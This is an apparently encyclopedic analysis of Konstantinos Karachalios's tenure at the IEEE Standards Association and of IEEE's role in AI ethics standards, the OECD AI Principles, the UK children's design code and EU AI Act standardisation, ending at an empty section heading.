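# Konstantinos Karachalios and IEEE's role in international AI governance

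## Karachalios's view of standards, law and engineers' responsibility

Konstantinos Karachalios, an engineer and former patent official, was managing director of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) from 2012 to 2023. IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association with some 400,000 members, and IEEE SA develops its technical standards, including those behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi. During his tenure IEEE SA began writing standards on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and Karachalios, his staff and IEEE's volunteers took that work to the OECD, the European Union and the Council of Europe. In his view, engineers had helped to create a political problem that lawmakers had to settle. He presented standards as what engineers could contribute, not as a substitute for legislation.

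### How a voluntary standard works

A voluntary standard is an agreed technical specification or process that nobody must follow unless a law, contract or buyer requires it. At IEEE SA, a committee of volunteers proposes a project. If the association's Standards Board authorises it, a working group writes a draft. A larger group then votes and comments on the draft, and the working group must address the comments. The draft needs approval from three quarters of those voting for or against it. According to IEEE SA's *The Standards Board (SASB)*, the board has 18 to 26 voting members, who review projects for consensus, due process, openness and balance (no single interest may dominate) and give final approval.

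The managing director leads the paid staff who run this process. Karachalios sat with the board as its secretary. He wrote his speeches, but volunteers drafted the standards and voted on them.

Companies follow most of IEEE's best-known standards out of self-interest. If a laptop maker ignores the Wi-Fi standard, its laptops can't connect to other people's routers. Ethics standards lack this built-in incentive, since a hiring program runs just as well if its makers never thought about the people it screens. Companies adopt such a standard when a customer writes it into a contract, when a certificate helps sales, or when a law gives them a reason to. A standards body that writes ethics standards therefore has a practical motive for wanting legislation, apart from any political one.

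### From reactor safety to the ethics of AI

Karachalios earned a doctorate in nuclear reactor safety at the University of Stuttgart and worked on French-German research that simulated large reactor accidents. He then spent 25 years at the European Patent Office, where he later worked on public policy. When he was appointed to IEEE SA, ANSI's *People on the Move* (2012) reported that he had been the office's liaison to standards bodies and its envoy to several United Nations organisations. By then he was used to arguing with governments about the public consequences of technology. The biography in Carnegie Council's *Konstantinos Karachalios* credits him with expanding IEEE's influence in "key techno-political areas".

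In June 2012, the association's president announced that Karachalios would start as managing director on 20 August (Mills, 2012, *New Managing Director of the IEEE-SA*). In December 2023, the Standards Board gave him an award for his service in that role, which the minutes date to 2012–2023 (IEEE SA, 2023). Alpesh Shah was the board's secretary by its next meeting, in March 2024 (IEEE SA, 2024). Karachalios later became an adviser to IEEE's executive director.

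IEEE SA launched a Global Initiative on the ethics of AI and autonomous systems in April 2016. Karachalios described its two tasks in *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development*, an article for IEEE's educational site, Standards University. The first was to write *Ethically Aligned Design*, a document of principles and recommendations. More than 100 people contributed to the first version, which contained over 80 issues and candidate recommendations and went out as an open call for comments. The second task was to propose standards. The article lists four: P7000, on a process for addressing ethical concerns during design; P7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems; P7002, on data privacy; and P7003, on algorithmic bias. (The "P" marks a draft.) By October 2019, IEEE SA was listing fourteen drafts in this 7000 series.

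IEEE 7000, a standard on ethics, sets out a process for engineers and does not tell them which values are right. The project team identifies the people a planned system will affect, finds out which of their values are at stake, ranks those values, and turns them into design requirements. It also keeps a record that lets someone else trace each requirement back to its origin. Work on the standard ran from 2016 to 2021, according to the project details listed with *Value Based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). The standard also has an international number, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

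Alongside its standards, IEEE developed a certification programme, first called ECPAIS and later IEEE CertifAIEd. It covered transparency, accountability and bias reduction, and organisations could earn marks for the processes around their AI products. The consultancy Accenture, Finland's Ministry of Finance, and the cities of Vienna and Espoo were early participants.

### The case for law

Karachalios stated his position most fully in his *Opening Speech* (2019), which he gave in Tirana on 21 October 2019 to an international conference of data protection and privacy commissioners, the officials who enforce privacy law. He noted that he was speaking in his own capacity and not necessarily for IEEE. The speech partly overlaps with an essay for the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights charity, and the two texts together give his full argument.

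Karachalios starts from the claim that technology is not neutral. *The Five Singularities We Have Created* dismissed speculation about computers taking control of humanity and focused on dangers he considered already present: nuclear weapons coupled to ever more complex computers, the warming climate, and a new form of power that works by tracking people. He pointed out that all of these grew out of science and technology, yet engineers had kept a "self-serving perception of inherent innocence or benevolence" about their work. He wrote that "the time of innocence is over" and wanted them to give up this perception.

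In Tirana, Karachalios argued that legislators do not keep pace with technology. If they did, even a non-neutral technology might do little political damage. He said that technologies develop and merge quickly while political institutions need time to understand what has happened, and that the gap is growing. He referred to "credible analyses" of this gap but named none, so the premise rests largely on his word.

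His case centres on what happens during the interval. Companies build services that encourage people to stay connected, collect what they do there, and profile them. Algorithms can re-identify people in anonymised data. He took from the sociologist Anthony Giddens the idea that empires arise from mastery of storage and transport, once of food and weapons and now of information. He argued that citizens whom others can see through and steer cannot act as independent political participants, so the loss of privacy harms democracy as a whole. He therefore rejected the usual description of privacy as something that each user trades for convenience. He saw children as the hardest case, because companies gather data about them from birth and treat them online as consenting adults.

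Karachalios argued that policymakers, businesses and technologists who found the situation untenable should together establish both "clear laws/rules and implementable technical standards". In the essay, he wrote that engineers should advise while governments are writing rules, then supply the tools and standards that help people carry out those rules.

He had made the same point more bluntly six months before Tirana, at a United Nations forum on the information society in Geneva. The live-captioned transcript, WSIS Forum's *The Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), records him saying, "We engineers can do our best, but it is not enough." He said politicians had to stop being intimidated by "the data barons" and regulate. Later in the session he called standards "recommendations to our peers". He said IEEE did not aspire to define what was ethically good for the whole world,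 since the answer would differ between America and Africa, but wanted to help people act on what mattered in their own setting. He also warned against acting as if everyone agreed on the subject, saying "we cannot pretend false harmony". In his view, corporations and states were both tempted by hegemony, and the technical community had a duty to oppose them.

Karachalios told the Geneva panel that robust standards take three or four years. This counts against his own argument, because if legislation is too slow for the technology, standards on that timetable are hardly a quick alternative. IEEE 7000 took about five years. P7008, a draft standard on the ethics of nudging, a practice he blamed on the platforms, was already on the Tirana list in 2019, and in December 2023 the Standards Board had before it a recommendation to extend the project to the end of 2025. His answer in Geneva was to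 run certification schemes and expert panels in the meantime. That helps, but a certificate issued before the standard is ready rests on criteria that have not yet gone through the full consensus process.

### The argument for holding back

Karachalios also reported his opponents' view that the gap is a good thing, because regulators should generally hold back to avoid stifling innovation. Their favourite example is the old rule that a man with a flag had to walk in front of a motor car. He replied that they assume innovation is always positive.

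The case for regulatory restraint does not depend on believing that new technology is always good, though some of its supporters may believe that. A regulator who acts early knows little about how people will use a technology and may forbid the wrong thing. Rules are also hard to repeal once companies have organised around them. And a large platform can afford a compliance department that a small rival cannot, so a badly designed law can entrench the companies that Karachalios wanted to restrain.

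Elsewhere in the speech he gives a stronger reply, that waiting also does harm. In some areas, he said, "the damage is taking place in front of our eyes". A child's profile cannot easily be withdrawn ten years later, once other companies have bought and used it. This is a good argument for acting early where the harm is visible and hard to undo, as with children's data. It is a much weaker argument for regulating algorithms in general, and he moves between the two without distinguishing them.

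### Neutral advisers and a technology that is not neutral

Karachalios's statements about neutrality seem to contradict each other. According to a conference biography published with the abstract of his talk (Karachalios, in *Leadership Strategies for Innovation and Technology*), he challenges "the commonly-held belief that science and technology are neutral". Yet in Tirana he complained that technical communities seldom bother to act "as a neutral advisor" to politicians, and in the 5Rights essay he proposed offering legislators "neutral and well-informed technical expertise". If engineers build their values into their machines, those values may also shape their advice.

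The most charitable reading is that Karachalios was using "neutral" in two senses. On this reading, a technology is not neutral, because its design favours some outcomes and some people over others, but an adviser can be neutral in the way an expert witness is, by not working for either side. His remarks in Tirana support this reading, since he was contrasting engineers with lobbies that have "practically unlimited resources". So does his claim in Geneva that people take part in IEEE's work as individuals and do not represent their company or country.

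Even on that reading, he claimed too much. Many of IEEE's volunteers work for companies with a stake in the result, whatever capacity they speak in. IEEE SA also has a class of "entity" projects, in which organisations hold the votes. IEEE sells standards and certification, and gains if a government refers to them. Karachalios also took a side when he told the commissioners in Tirana that engineers had to ally themselves with officials like them. An ally can give honest advice, but "independent of the platforms" would have described his offer better than "neutral".

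The distinction matters most when a question is both technical and political. An engineer can measure whether a hiring program rejects women more often than men, and can work out how equalising the rejection rates would change its error rates. Legislators have to decide which of those disparities the law should forbid. In Geneva, Karachalios talked of standards that would show how to "certify this system has no bias", as if bias were purely a matter of measurement. A certificate can only show that a system passed the particular tests for bias that somebody chose.

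### A law and a standard side by side

Protecting children online is the clearest case of a law and an IEEE standard addressing the same problem. The law is the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code. Parliament ordered the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, to write it under the Data Protection Act 2018. The code took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to adapt. It applies to online services that people under 18 are likely to use, even if the services are not aimed at them, and has fifteen provisions, which the ICO calls standards. A company must treat the best interests of the child as a primary consideration, collect no more data than it needs, and set privacy to high by default. It must also keep location tracking and profiling off by default unless it has a compelling reason not to, and may not use design tricks to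 nudge children into weakening their privacy.

The regulator and the courts must take the code into account, although breaching it is not an offence in itself. A company that ignores the code will struggle to show that it has obeyed data protection law. Fines for breaking that law run up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In November 2021, IEEE published IEEE 2089, a voluntary standard for age-appropriate digital services. It turns principles drawn up by 5Rights into a process for companies to follow throughout a product's life. The company establishes whether children use its service and how old they are, considers their rights and capacities, looks for risks, takes steps to reduce them, writes its terms so that children can understand them, and records its decisions. Nobody enforces the standard, but a buyer could make it a condition of a contract,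 and a company could cite it as evidence of care.

Suppose that a video app has many thirteen-year-old users and shows each user's location to friends. Under the code, the feature must be off by default unless the company can justify a different setting, and the ICO can act if the company does not comply. The code does not specify how a product team should discover the problem. A team that followed IEEE 2089 would have asked who its users were, listed the dangers of revealing a child's location, and recorded why it chose a particular setting. The company could then show that record to the regulator if asked. Karachalios wanted this division of labour, with the obligation in the law and the working method in the standard. The link between the two is loose, though, because UK law does not presume that a company following IEEE 2089 complies with the code, as EU law can for a product that follows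 a harmonised standard. The standard also appeared two months after the deadline for companies to conform to the code, too late to guide their first round of changes.

Karachalios's conference biography claims that his efforts contributed to "the passage of legislation" on age-appropriate design in the UK, California, Maryland and Indonesia. The evidence of his influence is strongest for the standard. In IEEE SA's *2089 Webinar Transcript*, the host introduces him as having encouraged and championed 5Rights in creating it. The notes attached to his Tirana speech also mention "very comprehensive inputs" by IEEE to the ICO's draft of the UK code. The ICO consulted on that draft in 2019, a year after Parliament had passed the Act requiring a code, so IEEE's comments could have affected the code's wording but could not have helped to pass the Act. The submission alone is not evidence that the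 ICO changed anything in response.

Beeban Kidron, the member of the House of Lords who founded 5Rights and led the campaign in Parliament for the code, has a better claim to the credit. ERSTE Foundation's *Three questions to Beeban Kidron OBE* (2026) says she played "a central role" in setting standards for online safety and privacy across the world. Karachalios, who calls Kidron a friend in the 5Rights essay, was an ally in that campaign and added a technical side to it. 5Rights was also a sponsor of the California bill, so any influence he had there probably came through the charity. The biography doesn't name anything specific he did in any of the four places.

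The standards work on children continued after he left the post. In March 2024 the Standards Board had recommendations before it to approve IEEE 2089.1, a companion standard on online age verification, and to open a project on terms and conditions for children. In a later article, *Saving Childhood*, Karachalios and Psarrou wrote that lawmakers in very different legal systems were converging on the view that the design of digital technology matters. In this account the lawmakers acted first, which fits the dates in the British case better than the biography does.

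## The OECD AI Principles and later global standards work

IEEE's standard for children's services came after the British law on the same subject, but IEEE was involved in the OECD AI Principles before governments had drafted anything. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum where 38 countries, most of them rich democracies, coordinate economic policy, adopted the principles in May 2019. They were the first AI principles that governments had agreed among themselves. Karachalios sat on the expert group that did the preparatory work. His membership is well documented, but there is very little evidence that he or IEEE changed the text.

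### From an expert group to a Recommendation

In April 2016, Japan presented a draft list of principles for AI research at a meeting of G7 ministers it hosted. Japan then encouraged the OECD to study the subject, according to Karine Perset, an OECD official working on AI policy, in the transcript of the Internet Governance Forum's *OF #39 Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and a conference in 2017. In May 2018 its Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which consists mainly of government delegates, agreed to form an expert group to work out what a set of principles should cover. The group, called AIGO, met twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and finally in Dubai in February 2019, according to the OECD's *AI policies and initiatives*.

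The OECD's list of participants names 55 members. National delegations supplied 31 of them, including the chair, Wonki Min, a Korean vice-minister who also chaired the parent committee. Two came from the European Commission, and thirteen were invited experts from places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Harvard. The other nine came from the four advisory committees through which outsiders take part in the OECD's digital work. Business had four members, and trade unions and civil society had two each. Karachalios was the only member from the Internet Technical Advisory Committee (ITAC), which represents the internet's technical community.

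Two other people from IEEE appear further down the list. Karen McCabe, a senior director on IEEE's staff, contributed as an additional expert for ITAC. Ali Hessami, who chaired the working group on the P7000 standard, helped one or more of AIGO's subgroups. The list gives no details, but the two subgroups with named moderators worked on the definition of AI and the AI system life cycle. Hessami may therefore have contributed more to the definitions than to the principles.

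Karachalios could argue for a wording in AIGO, but governments decided the final text of the Recommendation. The committee drafted it using AIGO's proposal, consulted other parts of the OECD, and approved the result at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The OECD's governing Council adopted it on 22 May. Forty-two governments signed up at once, six of them from outside the OECD, and in June the leaders of the G20, which includes China, welcomed principles drawn from it.

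An OECD Recommendation is not legally binding, unlike an OECD Decision. The notes published with the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe Recommendations as having "great moral force". Governments that adhere to one are expected to do their utmost to carry it out, and a member that doesn't intend to comply usually abstains.

The OECD AI Principles have their effect mostly when governments and international bodies copy them. The OECD (2024) found in its five-year review that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on them for national strategies, and that both the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention had adopted the OECD's definition of an AI system, as revised in November 2023. Wording that an expert proposes in a non-binding process can therefore end up in binding law, so it is worth finding out who proposed it.

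### How much of the text came from IEEE

The best evidence of IEEE's role is a remark Perset made in Geneva on 10 April 2019, after the committee approved the draft but before the Council adopted it. In the WSIS Forum transcript, Perset mentions "early work by the IEEE, The Future Society" and countries like Japan, who had come to the OECD to say that something very important was happening, that it could bring tremendous benefits, and that it required care.

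Perset's account supports the claim that IEEE helped to get AI onto the OECD's agenda. It isn't evidence about the text of the Principles, because Perset did not connect IEEE with any particular principle. The account was also partly a courtesy, since Karachalios and a co-founder of The Future Society were on the same panel. Retelling the story in November, Perset began with Japan and the G7 and mentioned IEEE only as an example of the technical community's presence in AIGO.

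The other possible evidence is resemblance between the texts. AIGO's members could read version 2 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, which IEEE had published in December 2017. The first edition came out on 25 March 2019, ten days after the committee had approved its draft, so governments can't have worked from the published document. Karachalios could, however, have told AIGO what was coming. The first edition kept the five general principles of version 2 and added three: data agency (people's control over their own data), effectiveness and competence. The table sets the OECD's five values-based principles, as first adopted, beside the nearest ones in version 2, which the OECD summarised in its 2019 survey of AI policies.

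| OECD principle (2019) | Nearest principle in version 2 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Prioritising well-being | IEEE wanted new measures of well-being to guide design; the OECD put growth first |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Human rights | The OECD added fairness, democratic values and labour rights |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | The OECD added that people should be able to challenge an outcome that harms them |
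| Robustness, security and safety | Awareness of misuse | The OECD covered safety in normal use as well as misuse, and added risk management |
| Accountability | Accountability | Very little; the OECD tied responsibility to each actor's role |

The overlap is wide, but almost everyone writing AI principles at the time used these headings. The same OECD survey lists about 25 sets of guidelines from companies, universities, governments, unions and engineers, and transparency, safety, accountability and human values recur across them. A better test is whether the OECD adopted the most distinctive of IEEE's five principles, well-being. It was distinctive because IEEE argued that traditional measures of prosperity miss much of what AI does to people's lives. The OECD used the word "well-being" but left out the argument. In 2019 it instead asked governments to develop metrics for AI research, development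 and deployment, and for progress in applying the OECD principles.

Other contributors have at least as strong a claim to have influenced the OECD principles. Japan's 2016 draft had eight principles, including transparency, security, safety and accountability, and it is closer to the OECD's principle on robustness than anything in IEEE's five. Civil society groups gave the OECD the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, which included a "right to human determination". The 2019 Recommendation lists "capacity for human determination" among the safeguards that AI actors should put in place. Because the phrase is unusual and the submission is known, the match is stronger evidence of influence than IEEE has for any passage, though it is not proof. At the November session, an EU representative said that the EU's priorities were "well reflected" in the text.

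Karachalios made an impression as a speaker. Sasha Rubel of UNESCO told the same audience that the managing director of IEEE "constantly says in his wonderful Greek accent, democracy, democracy, democracy". The Recommendation calls for respect for democratic values, but most of the governments that negotiated it were democracies and had little need for him to suggest this. Robert Strayer, a US State Department official on the panel, presented the principles as the shared values of democracies and contrasted them with China's use of facial recognition.

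IEEE (2025) stated in a press release that *Ethically Aligned Design* "informed various AI principles, including those of the OECD". This is probably right in a loose sense, since the OECD's staff knew the document and three people from IEEE took part in the work. IEEE does not say which principle the document informed, or how. The OECD's membership list, its account of the drafting and Perset's remarks do not link any passage of the Recommendation to IEEE or to Karachalios.

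### The clause on technical standards

IEEE had the most obvious stake in paragraph 2.5(c), which asks governments to encourage work on "multi-stakeholder, consensus-driven global technical standards" that help AI systems to be trustworthy and work together. "Multi-stakeholder" means companies, researchers and civil society take part as well as governments. "Consensus-driven" refers to a process like IEEE SA's, in which drafters must address objections. With a global standard, a company doesn't have to build a different product for each market.

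The duty is light because a government can meet it by paying for experts to attend meetings, without having to use the resulting standards in its laws or purchasing. The paragraph also does not specify which organisation should write the standards. IEEE SA fits the description, but so do the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which develop AI standards together in a committee called SC 42. Its chair, Wael Diab, helped AIGO's subgroups, as Hessami did. The idea could have come from either of them, or from a company or government that wanted one set of rules for all markets.

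Karachalios wanted both laws and standards. The OECD Recommendation supports standards but is much more cautious about law. It recommends that governments review and adapt their regulatory frameworks "as appropriate" to encourage innovation and competition.

Ministers revised the Recommendation on 3 May 2024, after Karachalios had left his post. They added passages on disinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and people's ability to override or shut down a system that behaves dangerously. They did not change the sentence on technical standards, and the OECD's 2026 edition still has the 2019 wording. The review that preceded the revision had proposed only one change to the principle on international cooperation, replacing "metrics" with "indicators" in the sentence after the one on standards.

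The review also surveyed the governments that had adopted the principles. Their main difficulty was turning broad values into practical measures, and several stressed the need to translate the principles into technical standards and certification. This supports Karachalios's view that principles need engineering work behind them. It reflects less well on the standards bodies, because these governments still saw a gap after IEEE had spent eight years on ethics standards and several on certification.

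### IEEE's standing since 2019

The OECD continued to use outside experts, launching a network of them called ONE AI in February 2020. The network had more than 400 participants by 2024, and its role is purely advisory under the OECD's terms of reference. ITAC may appoint up to two members and observers to each expert group, so IEEE can take part through ITAC but has no reserved place. The name AIGO now refers to a formal working party on AI governance that the OECD's digital committee created in 2022.

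McCabe became the most visible IEEE representative in this work. According to her OECD speaker biography, *Karen McCabe*, she represents ITAC in the expert community and steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative that Canada and France launched in 2020 to run joint research and pilot projects. She also leads IEEE's dealings with the OECD and the Council of Europe. IEEE's access therefore did not depend on Karachalios, and it continued after he left.

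In July 2025 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, launched the International AI Standards Exchange at a UN AI summit in Geneva. The exchange is a searchable database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, including more than 100 IEEE standards. According to IEEE, the project was prompted by a 2024 report by a UN advisory body on AI, which had recognised IEEE's standards. IEEE's president spoke at the launch, and the organisations that supply standards were to form a steering committee.

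IEEE still had a secondary role in the project. In the transcript of Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025), the ITU official who presented the database describes it as a collaboration with IEC and ISO "in partnership with" IEEE and others. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists the Exchange as a project with ISO and IEC, and lists IEEE's standards work separately.

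The distinction became sharper in December 2025, when ISO, IEC and ITU held a summit in South Korea and issued the Seoul Statement on AI standards. ITPro's *Technical standards bodies hope to deliver AI success with ethical development practices* reports that the three organisations made four commitments: to address the social as well as the technical side of AI, to improve their understanding of how standards affect human rights, to include more kinds of people in the work, and to help build expertise through public and private cooperation. IEEE had been working on the first two since 2016 but did not issue the statement with them.

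The most likely explanation is how the organisations are structured. ITU is an intergovernmental body. ISO and IEC are not, but each country belongs through a single national member, so a government that cares about a standard has an obvious way to express its views. IEEE's members are individuals and companies, and no country has a vote. Officials seem to treat this difference as important. In its 2019 survey, the OECD listed ISO under "Intergovernmental initiatives", which is not strictly correct, and IEEE under "Private stakeholder initiatives".

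IEEE still presents its standards as international. In its press release on the Exchange, Alpesh Shah, who succeeded Karachalios as managing director, said that IEEE SA adheres to the World Trade Organization's principles. The Seoul Statement is also only indirect evidence of what governments think, because ISO, IEC and ITU chose the signatories themselves. IEEE can partly solve the problem by publishing jointly with ISO and IEC, as it did with IEEE 7000, because governments that look only to those two bodies can then use the standard.

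## The European Union: expert guidelines, the AI Act and harmonised standards

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a company can gain a legal advantage by following standards published by three European bodies, and IEEE is not one of them. IEEE was more involved a few years earlier, when the EU wanted only voluntary ethics guidelines and three IEEE volunteers helped write them.

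### IEEE volunteers in the expert group

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, created its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), describes how its 52 members wrote the guidelines. They started from a statement on AI by another advisory body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. They published a draft in December 2018, revised it after more than 500 people commented, and issued the final version on 8 April 2019.

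Industry had 23 of the 50 members in the group's final line-up, more than academia (17) or civil society and public bodies (10), according to the EU's internal market commissioner (Breton, 2022, *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*).

Three members of the AI HLEG also had senior roles in IEEE's ethics initiative. Raja Chatila, a French roboticist, chaired the Global Initiative that produced *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its executive committee included Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, and Virginia Dignum. TU Delft, Dignum's university, announced her appointment to the AI HLEG in *Virginia Dignum and Aimee van Wynsberghe appointed in new High-Level Expert Group* (2018). The three could bring IEEE's ideas into the discussion, but they were not there to represent IEEE, which had no seat. Karachalios was not a member either. IEEE's position was therefore weaker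 than at the OECD, where Karachalios took part in person for the internet's technical community.

The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises their seven requirements: human control, technical safety and reliability, privacy and careful handling of data, transparency, fairness to different groups, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. A list of questions helps developers check their systems against each requirement, and the group issued a revised list in July 2020.

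The guidelines list standards among several non-technical ways to achieve these aims, on the reasoning that buyers can use them to recognise and reward ethical conduct. They cite ISO's standards and the IEEE P7000 series as current examples, and suggest that a "Trustworthy AI" label might one day confirm that a system meets particular technical standards. IEEE received no such mention in the OECD Recommendation. However, the guidelines do not call for the use of the P7000 series, and could hardly have done so in April 2019, because its main standards were still drafts.

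IEEE has claimed a broader influence. Clara Neppel, who runs its European operations, put the guidelines on a timeline of IEEE's influence on the AI landscape (Neppel (2022), in *Trustworthy AI*). It also includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out only a month after the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, so IEEE seems to have counted influence generously. IEEE published the first full edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* only two weeks before the AI HLEG's final guidelines and three months after the group's draft, so any influence on that draft must have come from the earlier versions or from what Chatila, Dignum and Rossi already knew. Such influence is plausible, but Smuha names the European Group on Ethics as the starting point, and her examples of earlier work by non-governmental organisations do not include IEEE.

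### When ethics became law

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Its most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or helps a bank decide who gets a loan. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep records, inform users, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The Act does not specify the technical means of meeting these requirements. Under EU product law since 1985, legislators have set "essential requirements" and standards bodies have supplied the technical detail.

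Three organisations can write harmonised standards: CEN for most industries, CENELEC for electrical engineering and ETSI for telecommunications. The process starts with a request from the Commission. For AI, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts, and its experts join through their national standards bodies. After a public enquiry, the members of CEN and CENELEC vote. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

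The citation creates the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must then show that the system does not comply. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance another way.

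A company that follows an IEEE standard gets no such presumption, although its records may still be good evidence. IEEE's text can gain this benefit only if CEN or CENELEC puts it into a European standard and the Commission cites that standard. The EU therefore adopted much the same division of labour that Karachalios had argued for, but assigned the standards work to other organisations.

### The Commission's scientists read IEEE's standards

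In 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, examined whether IEEE's work could help fill in the detail of the draft AI Act. Its experts compared the draft with eight IEEE documents: five standards or draft standards, and three sets of criteria from ECPAIS, IEEE's certification programme. Most were unfinished or not public, and IEEE SA, which Karachalios still led, supplied them. IEEE SA evidently had a working relationship with the Commission, although it had no formal role in EU standardisation.

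For *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023), two experts assessed each document separately and then agreed on its strengths and gaps. They also scored it from 0 to 1 on each relevant requirement of the Act, where 1 meant full coverage in the right amount of detail. The ECPAIS criteria on bias, for example, scored 0.38 on quality management. These were judgements by a small group, and Soler Garrido and colleagues warned readers not to rely on them alone. Other experts then compared the most promising documents with work by ISO and IEC.

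P7003, the draft on algorithmic bias, did well. The Act has no separate article on bias, but bias affects all its requirements for high-risk systems, and the nearest ISO/IEC specification was then little more than an outline. The two approaches were also complementary, since ISO and IEC classified unwanted bias by where it enters a system, whether through people, data or engineering, and IEEE by mechanism, such as omission or skew. The JRC recommended that European standardisers find a way to use P7003.

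P7001, on transparency, got a more mixed assessment. Its lower levels of transparency call for documentation and interactive training material, which fit the Act's rules on informing users. The higher levels call for explanations of a system's decisions, but the experts doubted that existing techniques could provide these reliably, since an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision. They found P7001 more valuable on record-keeping. It gives specific guidance on logging decisions, intermediate states and internal events, which an investigator would need after an accident, and they had found little comparable material elsewhere. But it offers almost nothing on how a person could intervene in a system's operation, which is also part of human oversight.

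The study was advice to CEN and CENELEC and did not state the Commission's official position. It is good evidence that people who knew the draft Act well found IEEE's work useful, but not that anyone later took the advice.

### IEEE 7000 and the Act's article on risk

IEEE 7000, the process standard for ethical design, best illustrates both the usefulness and the limits of IEEE's work. The JRC compared it with Article 9 of the Act, which covers risk management. IEEE 7000 addresses the product and the people it affects, and a company can demonstrate that it followed the standard's steps, whereas ISO/IEC 23894, a similar document from ISO and IEC, mostly gives organisations general guidance on risks to themselves.

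Suppose a company is developing software that helps banks decide on loans. Following IEEE 7000, its team consults borrowers as well as banks and learns that borrowers want to know why a bank refused them. The team turns this into a requirement that the software give the main reasons for each refusal, then designs a feature to meet it. An auditor can later trace the feature back to the borrowers' concern.

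A year after launch, the company retrains the software on new data, and it starts to reject far more people who have recently changed jobs. Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. IEEE 7000 mainly covers the early stages, from concept to development, so the team could have followed every step and still have no procedure for noticing the problem. Soler Garrido and colleagues also found that the standard contained little about risks specific to AI, such as those from training data or opaque models.

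Their other reservation concerned values. IEEE 7000 requires a team to give priority to legal requirements but can otherwise accommodate different sets of values. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights in particular, so an assessor would have to check which values the team had chosen as well as whether it had followed the process. Karachalios had presented this neutrality as a virtue in Geneva. It probably is one for a standard that engineers use in many countries, but it is a gap for EU law because the legislators have already decided which interests come first.

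IEEE 7000 had a possible route into European standards. ISO and IEC adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, published in November 2022 (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). CEN has an agreement with ISO, and CENELEC has one with IEC, that let them adopt international standards in full or refer to them, so they could take up IEEE 7000 as an ISO/IEC standard. The problem of scope remained, because the joint version still covers only concept exploration and development.

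International status alone does not make a standard sufficient to meet the AI Act's requirements. The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard for managing AI in an organisation, could satisfy the Act's article on quality management. It concluded that the two differed too much in their aims and their definitions of "risk", and asked for a new European standard instead.

JTC 21 also wrote its own draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation coordinates, the committee finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry. The draft covers a system's whole life cycle and addresses risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. The JRC had found IEEE 7000 lacking on both points, but this doesn't show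 that the drafters built on IEEE's work, because the Act itself requires both.

No public evidence shows how much IEEE content, if any, CEN and CENELEC have used. Their rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, so outsiders can't trace a clause to its source. IEEE saw an opportunity to have its standards used. In a 2022 presentation, Neppel noted that the European bodies could draw on existing international standards, and listed less duplication, speed and global reach as the benefits. When the European Commission gives examples of international organisations whose work European experts contribute to, it names ISO, IEC and ITU but not IEEE.

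### The law waits for its standards

The Commission's first request, made in May 2023, gave the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC until April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how they fitted together.

The EU responded by postponing the rules. The European Parliament research service's guide to the law's timetable, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the missing standards as one reason for the delay. EU governments gave the change final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside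 products that other EU laws already regulate apply from 2 August 2028.

By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one of the standards, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed and cited it. Karachalios had complained in Tirana that law could not keep up with technology, but in this case legislators finished the AI Act and then had to wait for engineers to write the standards.

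### A joint specification outside the official system

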